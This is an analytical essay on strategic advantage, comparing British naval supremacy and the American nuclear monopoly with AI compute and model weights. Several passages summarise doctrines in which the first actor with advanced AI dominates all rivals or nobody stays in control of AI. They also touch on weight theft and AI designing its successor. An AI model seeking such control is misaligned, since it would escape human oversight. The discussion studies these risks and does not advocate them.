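# Physical and informational sources of strategic advantage, and whether AI differs in kind

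## What makes a source of power physical or informational?

States gain power over one another from physical things, such as fleets, fissile material and factories, and from knowledge, such as designs, codes and methods. Every shipyard can use the same battleship design at once, but the ship itself can be in only one place. The battlecruiser *Kongo*, which Japan ordered from the British firm Vickers in 1910, gave Japan both a ship and a design. After delivery, according to The National Interest's *Japan's Powerful Kongo-Class Battleships Had British 'DNA'*, it served as a "floating blueprint" for three sister ships built in Japanese yards. Britain was Japan's ally at the time, and the sale did not take any ships from its own fleet. In the Second World War, the *Kongo* and its sisters fought against British, American and Dutch forces.

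A source of advantage is physical if only one party can use it at a time, as with ships, uranium, factories or computer chips. Knowledge and code are informational sources because others can copy them without the owner losing them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the distinction important again because an AI system is a computer file but needs large numbers of scarce machines to run.

### Strategic and decisive advantage

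A strategic advantage is a superiority that lets a state get outcomes its rivals would otherwise prevent. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) rates how strategic an asset is by multiplying its importance, its externality and its "nationalization". Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a gain or danger to the country that individual firms or military services leave out of their own calculations. Nationalization is the degree to which that gain or danger falls on one country and not on its rivals. If any of the three is zero, the product is zero. The M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but most states can build or buy such guns, so they need no special attention from the state. Basic medical research does a great deal of good but gives its home country little advantage, because the results spread. The formula was written to help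 governments choose which assets to look after, a narrower purpose than explaining power, but it shows that an advantage depends on a state's position relative to its rivals as well as on the asset itself.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, a lead in technology and other respects large enough that its holder could achieve "complete world domination". How large the lead must be depends on the period and the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party must also be safe from attack.

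It also requires much more than being stronger. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where a far more powerful state failed to impose the government it wanted. He also cites the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have driven off visitors with stone-age weapons. The island is weak evidence, as he partly concedes, because nobody stands to gain much by subduing it. The wars are better evidence, though they show only what the stronger side could do with the effort and losses it was willing to accept.

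Writers on AI disagree about whether it could meet that standard. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", on which the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI could neutralise every opponent's defences using few resources, and a "replacement doctrine", on which AI takes over much human work without letting any one actor prevail over all the others. Proponents of a third, the "extinction doctrine", expect AI to advance as fast as proponents of the dominance doctrine do, but think nobody would stay in control of it. Much of the disagreement is about whether an early lead would grow until nobody could catch up or shrink, as leads usually have.

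### Rivalry and excludability

Economists have terms for the difference between a ship and its design. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) takes two properties of goods from the study of public finance. A good is rival if one party's use of it rules out another's, and nonrival if any number of parties can use it at once without interfering with each other. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Rivalry comes from the nature of the good, but excludability also depends on law and protective measures, so it can change while the good stays the same. A computer program is nonrival in every country, but encryption or copyright enforcement may make it excludable in some.

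Most rival goods are also excludable, since whoever holds one can usually refuse to hand it over. Knowledge fits this pattern less well, because a design that took a great deal of work to create can be reproduced with a photocopier. Whoever develops a new set of instructions pays a fixed cost once and can then reuse them without limit, which Romer treats as the defining feature of technology.

His worked example is a maker of disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and turns out 100,000 drives a year. To double its output it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. Now suppose that 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. A firm that doubles everything, design work included, makes twice as many drives and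 each holds half as much again, so it ships three times the storage for twice the inputs. Write A for the nonrival inputs, X for the rival ones and F for output. Then

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), but F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).

Economists call this increasing returns to scale. A good idea is worth more to a state that has more ships, factories or soldiers to apply it to. A better gunnery method takes no more work to develop for a navy of a hundred ships than for a navy of ten.

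Knowledge has this reach because it is easy to copy, but this also threatens its owner's monopoly. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) observed that an owner without legal protection cannot simply sell information on the open market, because any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and destroy the monopoly. The owner could instead keep the information for private use, but others may be better placed to exploit it. Keeping it secret is also difficult, because using information productively reveals at least part of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Arrow thought legal property rights could provide only a partial barrier, since it is hard to say where one item of information ends and a similar one begins.

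Arrow was writing about firms within one legal system. Legal barriers to copying are even weaker between hostile states. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that patents, contracts and criminal law are far from perfectly effective at stopping the copying of ideas, especially across borders. A state that wants to keep an idea from an enemy must therefore rely mainly on secrecy. Arrow's point about use applies fully here, because a state gains little leverage from a weapon so secret that nobody ever sees it.

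### Tacit knowledge and the scarce component

Tacit knowledge is skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people and organisations hold but written instructions do not convey. According to an article in The Independent, even an experienced scientist may need face-to-face teaching or long trial and error to master an unfamiliar laboratory procedure. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that bomb design depends so heavily on such skill that the weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented if no designers trained successors. In Romer's terms, such skill is a rival good. The ability to add belongs to a particular body, which can be in only one place at a time, and teaching a second person to add takes as much work as teaching the first. A team of experienced engineers is therefore economically more like a shipyard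 than a blueprint, so the division between physical and informational sources does not neatly match the division between objects and ideas.

Real advantages mix all of these. Michael Aaron Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives an admittedly incomplete list of what a state needs for a nuclear weapon: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions able to manage a huge construction project, and a test site. The list includes materials and buildings, people with rare skills, and organisations that took years to form, so it is not useful to ask whether the bomb is "really" a physical or an informational source of power.

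It is more useful to ask which component is scarce, meaning which one rivals lack and cannot soon obtain. If every physics department could sketch a workable bomb but few countries could make the fissile material, the advantage would be physical for practical purposes, however important the original physics was. What is scarce can also change. Uranium ore looked precious in the 1940s, but prospectors then found it to be plentiful, as Ding and Dafoe note. Japan had the design for the *Kongo* class but at first lacked some of the physical inputs, which it learned to make within a few years. According to Navypedia, *Hiei*, the first of the Japanese-built sisters, used about 30 percent foreign materials and equipment, and the next two used none.

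### How an AI model combines the two

A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, developers run huge amounts of text, images or other examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Programmers do not write the resulting skill down as rules. The first and most computationally intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers then refine the model for particular uses. The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the same report, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and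 Safeguards*. Using the finished model to answer a question or do a task is called inference.

Both training and inference consume compute, the processing power that comes from chips and the electricity to run them. Compute is a fully physical source of advantage. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a chip running one party's calculation cannot run another's at the same time. Whoever holds the chip can cut off everyone else by unplugging it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares chips to uranium in this respect.

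Model weights, the file of numbers produced by training, are at the other extreme. Anyone with the file can copy it, and some developers publish theirs as open-weight models for anyone to download. For a developer that keeps its weights secret, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a successful theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. Even without a theft, Arrow's remark that use reveals information applies, because a rival can train its own model on the answers a stronger model gives customers, a technique called distillation.

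Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them, just as someone who steals a ship's plans still needs steel to build it. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that if models come to depend on more computation each time they are used, a given stock of chips can run fewer copies at once, and guarding the weights matters somewhat less.

AI shows a stronger form of the increasing returns in Romer's disk-drive example. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen, according to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*. If T is the compute used for training and I is the compute used to run copies, doubling I doubles the number of copies and the output. Increasing T makes a better model, which gets more done with each unit of I. Epoch AI therefore writes output as proportional to I × Tᶜ, where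 c measures how much running compute a developer can save by using more training compute. Its earlier work put c at around 1, with wide uncertainty. At that value, a developer that doubles its chips, and so doubles both T and I, gets four times the output. This result holds at constant prices and over a limited range, because past some point extra training no longer makes up for the compute withheld from running the model. *AI and the Economy* (2026) adds another source of increasing returns, which is that developers can use data from a model's users to improve it.

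### Three tests, and what a difference in kind would be

Leads as unlike as a fleet, a bomb and an AI model become comparable if one puts the same three questions to each.

A lead is self-reinforcing if a larger lead makes the leader grow faster relative to its rivals. A widening absolute gap does not prove this. Suppose one state has 100 units of industrial capacity, another has 80, and both grow by 10 percent a year. After ten years they have about 259 and 207. The gap has grown from 20 units to 52, but the leader is still 25 percent ahead. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) draws a similar main distinction, between a temporary first-mover gain that rivals erode through imitation and investment, and a regime in which economic feedback widens the asymmetry and steadily limits the follower's ability to compete.

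Sources of power differ in how much time and money rivals need to replicate them, whether by copying or by independent invention. This depends on which component is scarce. Rivals can match a published method quickly, but they may need decades to develop a skilled workforce or a chain of specialised factories.

Whether a leader can contain a source of power depends most on its excludability. Containment is anything the leader does to stop a capability or its inputs from reaching others, through law, secrecy, export controls or force. A leader that cannot keep an idea secret may still be able to deny rivals the materials they need to use it. During the First World War, for example, Britain's blockade cut Germany off from Chile's nitrates, which made up almost 80 percent of the world's supply.

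The answers affect one another. A lead that does not reinforce itself lasts about as long as rivals take to replicate it, and containment can only lengthen that time. A self-reinforcing lead may survive even easy copying if the leader advances faster than rivals can copy.

AI could differ from earlier sources of advantage in degree or in kind. It differs in degree if the same relations hold but operate faster or on a larger scale, as when a hacker obtains in an afternoon a design that once took spies years to get. It differs in kind if it introduces a relation that no earlier source had. Feedback alone would not make AI different in kind, because factory profits have long paid for more factories, and machine tools are used to make more machine tools.

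Two proposed differences between AI and earlier sources of power deserve closer consideration. The first starts from Romer's example of the ability to add, which is rival because it is tied to a person's body. Training an AI puts skills, including some that nobody has managed to write down, into a file that its owner can copy. Epoch AI concludes that an economy of AI workers gains from replicating its workers as well as from the innovation that benefits an economy of human workers. A sceptic can reply that the pocket calculator made addition copyable long ago, so AI only widens the range of skills that can be copied. The second difference, on which the dominance doctrine depends, is that an AI could do the research needed to build its successor. Uranium cannot design a better bomb, but computers have helped engineers design computers for decades. The claim therefore requires that AI set the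 pace of research and that human researchers no longer limit it.

A claim of difference in kind is false if the same relation existed in even one earlier case, however slow or small. A claim of difference in degree has to be tested by measurement. A difference in degree is not necessarily less important, since a familiar process running ten times faster can still let one rival overtake another.

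## What did British naval supremacy require, and what wore it down?

For a hundred years after the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Britain had the largest and most powerful navy in the world. According to the Churchill Archives Centre, the navy allowed it to build an overseas empire and trade safely worldwide. Most of this advantage was physical, since it depended on ships and the yards, bases and crews that kept them at sea. In 1898 Britain had 39 first-rate capital ships, the largest class of warship, and Germany had 8 (Skold, 2023, *The Race with No Finish Line*). By 1914 Britain had only about three for every two German ones, although its naval budget had more than doubled.

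### What the fleet depended on

In March 1889 Lord George Hamilton, the minister in charge of the navy, told the House of Commons that the fleet should "at least be equal to the naval strength of any two other countries" (recorded in Hansard). Hamilton presented this as a rule that earlier ministers had followed, and it became known as the two-power standard. The government had France and Russia in mind, according to Peden (2007), in *The dreadnought era, 1904–1914*. By the 1900s the rule called for a fleet 10 percent stronger than the next two combined, according to Brown (1989), in *The Surface Fleets of World War I*.

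To meet the standard, Hamilton asked for 70 ships, ten of them battleships, at a cost of £21.5 million. According to Hansard, the government proposed to pay £10 million of this over seven years and the rest over five, which would let it order many ships at once and spread the cost. This required dependable taxes and good credit, but only a small share of national income. Skold calculates that the naval budget averaged 0.86 percent of gross national product (GNP) between 1875 and 1898. It passed 2 percent in 1913. The budget rose from £22.3 million in 1898 to £51.6 million in 1914.

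Fast building was another advantage. Hamilton said that France took nearly ten years to complete a battleship, while he expected Britain's new first-class battleships to take three and a half to four. The navy could therefore wait until a rival tried a new design and still get its own ship to sea first in response. This speed required industrial capacity as well as money. Some British ships had waited months or years for their guns, and only a few firms could make armour plate and steel castings.

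It was harder to add trained crews than to increase budgets. Lord Charles Beresford, an admiral and member of Parliament, later warned Winston Churchill, who ran the navy from 1911, that if six new dreadnoughts appeared by magic, the navy could man them only by taking other ships out of service. Churchill answered "Naturally," in the exchange reproduced by the Comms Museum.

Steamships also needed coal wherever they went. Hamilton pointed out that European naval powers other than Britain and France had few bases outside Europe. In 1889 a secret committee in Hong Kong wrote in the Colonial Office's *Reply to Defence Circular* that losing the base there would end all British power in the Chinese seas and the western Pacific. Telegraph cables, and later wireless, linked the bases, so London could send orders to distant ships. According to Brown, when war began in 1914, forces protected by the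 Royal Navy quickly eliminated Germany's overseas stations.

### The *Dreadnought* and the German response

In October 1905 the naval dockyard at Portsmouth began work on HMS *Dreadnought*. A typical battleship of the time carried four 12-inch guns and various smaller ones, and steamed at 15 to 18 knots. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, and its turbines could drive it at almost 21 knots continuously, according to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Battleship Design*. The yard finished it in December 1906. It took only fourteen months, which was unusually quick, because the builders used guns and turrets already made for other ships. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, also ordered three battlecruisers, which had similar guns but less armour, to make them faster. Counts of "dreadnoughts" usually include both battleships and battlecruisers of this kind.

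Such ships were expensive. According to Brown, *Colossus*, a dreadnought that Britain began in 1909, cost £1.69 million, and its German contemporary *Ostfriesland* cost £2.30 million. The comparison is rough because the two navies divided their accounts differently, but Brown also thinks British guns were much cheaper and quicker to make. Prices kept rising. Hansard's *Battleships (Cost)* (1912) gives about £1.71 million for the battleship *Orion* and £1.94 million for the battlecruiser *Lion*, and these figures seem to exclude the guns.

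Germany had been expanding its fleet since 1898 under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, its navy minister. Tirpitz relied on a common belief among strategists that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance in battle. He thought a German fleet of that size would force Britain to treat Germany as a world power. Germany began its first dreadnoughts in June 1907, according to Sondhaus's building dates in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, 20 months after Britain had begun the original *Dreadnought* and six months after Britain had finished it. The first German dreadnought, *Nassau*, was ready in October 1909, by which time Britain had completed eight.

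Britain nearly lost this head start through its own choices. To free money for social programmes, a Liberal government cut the number of new capital ships from four in the 1905 programme to three in each of the next two years, and then to two. In 1908 Germany raised its rate from three a year to four. By the end of that year Britain had ten dreadnoughts built or under construction and Germany had nine.

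A public panic followed. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told Parliament in March 1909 to expect 17 German dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and the opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, expected 21. Tirpitz announced that there would be 13, and only in late 1912. By Sondhaus's dates, Germany had completed nine by that spring. The Spectator (1909) reported that the First Lord of the Admiralty, Reginald McKenna, had admitted that Britain no longer knew how fast Germany was building. Parliament approved eight new ships, as many as British factories could supply with heavy guns in a year, and Australia and New Zealand paid for two more.

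The table combines Skold's count for 1898, Sondhaus's for 1908 and 1911, and 1914-1918-online's for 1914.

| Date | Britain | Germany | Ratio | Ships counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 39 | 8 | 4.9 | First-rate capital ships |
| End of 1908 | 10 | 9 | 1.1 | Dreadnoughts built or under construction |
| Spring 1911 | 27 | 17 | 1.6 | Dreadnoughts built or under construction |
| August 1914 | 29 | 17 | 1.7 | Dreadnoughts in the two fleets |

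Skold counts only the ships that ranked as first-rate in each year and gets a lower ratio for 1914, 1.48. By the same method, the average for 1906 to 1915 was 1.66.

### Did the new design reset the race?

Critics at the time and since have accused Fisher of throwing away Britain's lead. Britain had about fifty modern first-class battleships in 1905, according to History of War's *British Battleship Classes of the First World War*. If only dreadnoughts counted, that fleet was suddenly worth very little, and Germany could start the new competition almost level with Britain. The count of ten to nine at the end of 1908 fits this account well.

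However, Britain's lead in older ships lost its value over several years, not all at once in 1906. The Spectator (1912) reported Churchill's view that these ships still gave Britain a great advantage. According to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, Churchill wanted 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany had, and expected to need a larger margin as the older ships declined in fighting value.

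Britain could not have kept the idea to itself either. Ross points out in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had published a sketch of a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns in a widely read naval annual in 1903, and that an American officer proposed a similar ship the same year. The United States began two ships of the new type in December 1906.

The historian John Brooks grants that ships like *Dreadnought* may have been inevitable but thinks Britain should have waited. It could have kept improving its existing battleships until another country built the first ship of the new type, then used its faster shipyards to overtake that country. Ross objects that Fisher's battlecruisers were already on order, and that a slower battleship with fewer heavy guns would have looked obsolete beside them. Ross's objection explains why *Dreadnought* made sense within Fisher's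 plans, but it does not fully answer Brooks, because Britain could also have waited to build the battlecruisers.

On the other reading, the reset hardly mattered, because Britain could outbuild anyone. Asquith doubted this in 1909. He told the Commons it was no longer true that Britain took 24 months to build a ship and Germany 30, because Germany had greatly enlarged its slipways and its gun and turret works, according to Papers Past. The ships that followed suggest he was too pessimistic. Britain finished *Colossus* and *Hercules*, begun in July 1909, in about two years. Germany began *Friedrich der Grosse* six months later and took 33 months. Design improvements caused some German delays, according to Sondhaus, and Brown adds that Krupp, the German arms maker, had limited capacity to produce heavy guns.

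Britain also spent more. Brown's figures for shipbuilding from 1906 to 1914 add up to about £170 million for Britain and £85 million for Germany. Britain put about 65 percent of its construction money into capital ships and Germany 72 percent, so Britain spent roughly 1.8 times as much on them. That ratio is only an estimate, because the two budgets covered somewhat different things, but it is close to the ratio of dreadnoughts in 1914.

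Both readings are partly right, because a new design reduces the value of existing ships but not the capacity to build more. As the older ships mattered less, the ratio between the fleets fell from almost five to one towards the ratio of current spending, which was less than two to one. Britain's capacity let it win the race, but at greater expense and by a much narrower margin than it had held in 1898.

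Capacity also depended on political willingness to pay. In 1909 the chancellor of the exchequer, David Lloyd George, proposed to fund both the fleet and social programmes through higher taxes, three-quarters of which would fall on the richest tenth of the population. The House of Lords rejected his budget, and it passed only after a general election. Churchill later said the budget had allowed armaments to grow without further taxes or loans, according to Papers Past's *The Naval Race*. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, put his own tax reform to the Reichstag in June 1909, lost, and resigned the following month. Germany also had to pay for a much larger army. Its spending on new warships levelled off after 1911, while Britain's continued to rise.

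### Feedback, copying and containment

British trade brought in tax revenue, which paid for warships, and the warships made trade safer. Hamilton said in 1889 that the tonnage Britain had added to its merchant fleet in ten years nearly equalled the steam tonnage of the rest of the world. The merchant fleet also supplied trained seamen for the naval reserve. Foreign customers helped keep the shipyards in practice, and the ships they ordered could serve as a reserve too. In 1903 Britain bought two battleships that Chile had ordered but could not pay for, and in 1909 there was talk of buying two dreadnoughts that British yards were building for Brazil.

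This feedback did not make the lead grow without limit, partly because warships wear out. According to Hansard, a critic of Hamilton's plan told the Commons in May 1889 that a more valuable fleet would lose more value each year, so a higher standard would permanently raise the cost of upkeep. A navy with N capital ships that each last L years must build N/L a year to stay the same size. Tirpitz wanted 60 capital ships, each with a life of 20 years, which would have committed Germany to building three a year indefinitely. Pay and pensions grew as well. In Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912 13* (1912), Churchill called such charges "automatic and uncontrollable".

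More ships did not necessarily bring more trade. Skold considers the money spent on confronting Germany a dead loss to the empire's finances. British GNP growth slowed from about 2.1 percent a year in 1875–1898 to 1.6 percent in 1899–1913. Skold suggests that naval taxes may have contributed, though the figures cannot prove it. Rivals could also prosper without ruling the sea. According to Brown, German industrial production rose by 85 percent between 1898 and 1914 and British production by 40 percent, which left the two about level. These figures imply that Britain was about a third ahead in 1898, a lead that should have widened by 1914 if it had been self-reinforcing.

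Germany could copy *Dreadnought*'s design quickly because, as the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue, its industry already had most of the necessary skills. Expanding its capacity to build such ships took longer, because it needed more slipways, gun-mounting shops and trained workers. McKenna estimated that one dreadnought gave full employment to about 7,000 men for two years. Asquith's alarm in 1909 shows that a country that already made plenty of steel could match Britain's yards within a decade or so. Bases were harder to reproduce, since other empires had already taken many of the best harbours and Britain lay between Germany's coast and the Atlantic.

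Britain had no good way to stop Germany from building. It controlled no material that German yards lacked, and by 1914 Germany was making more than twice as much steel as Britain. The obvious alternative was to attack the German fleet while it was still young, as Tirpitz's critics in Germany feared. But when its lead was greatest, Britain was still focused on France and Russia, and it did not see the German programme as a threat until about 1906, when the German navy had already become the second largest in the world.

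Negotiation failed too. In March 1909 the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed that each country's naval attachés inspect the other's shipbuilding. Germany refused, because Tirpitz wanted to keep the size and quality of his newest ships secret. By the end of the year the two sides were close on numbers. Tirpitz would accept 15 British capital ships for every 10 German ones, and the British Admiralty wanted 16. But the Germans also wanted Britain to promise neutrality if another power attacked Germany, and Grey could not reconcile that with Britain's understandings with France and Russia.

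Britain found it easier to confine Germany's finished warships than to stop Germany from building them. In the First World War it closed the exits from the North Sea, and the German battle fleet spent most of the war in port. At Jutland in 1916, the only major battle between the two fleets, Britain had 37 dreadnoughts and Germany had 21. The British performance was disappointing, but the Germans could not break the blockade.

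### How the supremacy ended

Britain had begun to narrow its naval aims before the war. The United States by then had one of the two largest foreign navies, and British planners regarded war with it as unthinkable. In April 1909 the Admiralty dropped the two-power standard and aimed instead for 60 percent more capital ships than Germany. In February 1913 Churchill confirmed that Britain would have that margin in completed dreadnoughts by the end of March, according to Hansard (1913). The target was realistic partly because it left out other navies.

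An alliance with Japan in 1902 and understandings with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907 let Britain bring more of its fleet home. In 1912 it withdrew battleships from the Mediterranean and relied more on the French navy there. That year Churchill suggested that Canada, Australia and the other dominions should patrol the empire while Britain faced the strongest enemy in home waters. Britain was still the greatest naval power, but it now depended on other countries' goodwill to protect seas it had once policed itself.

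Historians disagree about how far the naval race led to the war that followed. Sondhaus argues that Britain's determination to win the race made war with Germany inevitable. Skold more cautiously claims that it helped push Britain towards France and Russia, so that in the crisis of 1914 Germany was the only power Britain considered fighting. Skold's claim fits the evidence better, since the war began in the Balkans and naval tension had eased after 1912.

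Victory in the First World War removed the German fleet but left Britain much poorer. By 1921 the navy had retired its early dreadnoughts as well as the ships that *Dreadnought* had outclassed, because even idle ships needed crews and repairs, according to a report in Papers Past. The United States could afford to build more warships than Britain. Although no rival had defeated its battle fleet, Britain accepted equality with the American navy in capital ships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

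## What did the American nuclear monopoly require, and what did it achieve?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Its advantage was absolute, unlike Britain's naval supremacy, which had consisted of owning more warships than its rivals. But the American advantage was far shorter than Britain's, and it won fewer concessions from the Soviet Union than American leaders had hoped.

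### Plants, workers and bombers

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, and the kind of uranium atom that works in a bomb makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. As the historian Michael Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a country must build an industry to separate those atoms or to make plutonium from the rest. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme assisted by Britain and Canada, did both. By the summer of 1945 it had two industrial methods of enriching uranium and three large reactors. The United States had spent about $2 billion on the project, according to Bell in *The Foundations of a New World Order*.

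Soviet figures show how much labour a nuclear weapons industry could take. The historian David Holloway cites an official count of more than 600,000 people in the Soviet project in 1951 (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). About half looked for uranium or mined it, more than 200,000 worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made fissile material.

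The American stockpile grew slowly at first. The table compares the official count, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), with the number of bombs that Bell reports American war plans called for. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Weapons | Total yield (megatons) | Bombs called for in a war plan |
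|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 34 on 24 cities (*Broiler*) |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 133 on 70 cities (*Trojan*) |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 220 on 104 cities (*Offtackle*) |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists different figures, 110 weapons for 1948 and 235 for 1949, but the declassified count is more reliable.

Each plan called for more bombs than the country had, partly because the planners did not know the true number. Senator Brien McMahon complained in a 1949 speech that only a few officials and senior officers knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). In *Broiler*, the planners assumed at least 100, according to Battle's *Atomic Cowboys* (2026).

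Getting the bombs to Soviet targets was harder still. Until 1948 the B-29 was the only aircraft that could carry them, and from 1946 to mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 B-29s had the necessary equipment, according to Avey, in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*. Battle puts the number at 22 for 1947. These aircraft needed bases abroad, and air force leaders privately accepted that crews would have to fly one-way missions to hit some targets. In 1948 a team of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could prepare only two a day, so getting the whole stockpile ready would have taken 25 days.

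When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force, Strategic Air Command, in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. Over 303 practice runs, half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet from the target, too far for a Hiroshima-type weapon to be effective. The force improved slowly. *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988) reports that by June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to carry them. The country still kept all of those aircraft at home, and planners thought it would take three months of bombing to make the Soviet Union submit.

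American factories built 4 weapons in 1947 and 123 in 1949. Output grew because the United States put in more effort and solved production problems. The growth was not self-reinforcing, because a larger stockpile did not speed up production of the next bomb. The larger stockpile also did not slow the work of Soviet scientists.

### Secrecy and the control of ore

The United States tried to prolong its monopoly by keeping knowledge and materials from other countries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 placed the weapons under a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which shared little even with the military officers who would have to use them. United Nations talks on international control of atomic energy began that year and failed.

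During the war, American secrecy itself revealed that the United States had a secret nuclear project. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred this when he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. According to The New York Review of Books, he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge that the Soviet Union start its own project.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also hoped to control the supply of uranium. In 1944 the United States and Britain agreed with Belgium to buy ore from the Belgian Congo containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, as the U.S. State Department's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs* records. The American and British governments bought it through a joint agency, the Combined Development Trust, which Groves chaired.

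In a December 1945 letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves reported that the trust's members controlled 97 percent of uranium output from the countries then producing it. But he added that if other countries developed their large low-grade deposits over the next ten years or more without regard to cost, the trust's share of these would be only 35 percent, and Russia and Argentina would have the rest. Groves thought Russia could not make much use of its ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

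Stalin did disregard them. In January 1946 he told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, to spare no expense. In August 1945 Soviet leaders had not known where they would get uranium, and Holloway describes the first search as something close to panic. In 1946 they found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany. Uranium had seemed rare mainly because few people had had a reason to look for it.

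Controlling ore did delay the Soviet project. At the end of the war, American forces removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany they were about to hand over to the Soviets. Soviet scientists found another 100 tons hidden in the town of Neustadt, and Kurchatov reportedly said this saved a year in building their first reactor. If 100 tons made that much difference, losing ten times as much probably mattered too. But the delay could last only until the new mines were producing.

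### How long did Americans expect it to last?

American decisions about armies, alliances and diplomacy depended on when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The table lists some of the forecasts Gordin has collected, along with the Soviet government's own target date, calculated from Holloway's statement in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the first test came 20 months late.

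| Forecaster | When made | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | About the end of 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Soviet government (target) | 1946 | About the start of 1948 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
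| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |
| Actual first test | | 29 August 1949 |

Groves told the War Department in September 1945 that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years to build an atomic bomb at a normal peacetime pace, and he doubled that figure for the Senate two months later. Vandenberg, the only American in the table who guessed too early, had changed his estimate to five years by April 1946.

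Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew how much industrial work a bomb required and how much of the known ore the United States controlled. He was right that these would be the main obstacles, but he did not foresee how far Stalin would go to overcome them. The Soviet government could starve the civilian economy of resources, strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe and send prospectors across Central Asia without fear of unrest at home. Groves also knew more than anyone about Soviet spying on his project, yet he seems to have left it out of his estimates.

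Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them, so they expected a Soviet bomb sooner. Their guess of five years was close, but partly by luck, because they underestimated the industrial problems. The forecast was also vague, since few people said whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a force able to strike America. Those who predicted five years in 1945 were still predicting five years in 1948.

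### Spies, a published report and Soviet industry

Before Germany invaded in June 1941, two Soviet physicists had calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of fissile material. That October, a Soviet agent in London obtained a secret British report that concluded a bomb was feasible. The Soviet government did nothing with it for a year, partly because German troops were approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. When Kurchatov read the report in late 1942, he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

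Later spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, sent information from inside the Manhattan Project. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where it came from. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he suggested promising ideas at seminars, and the other scientists did their own research on them. The stolen material therefore saved them from many mistakes, but they still had to learn to do each step themselves. A popular account, MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, puts the usual estimate of the time saved at one to two years. Holloway agrees that spying sped up the project but thinks Soviet physicists could have managed without it.

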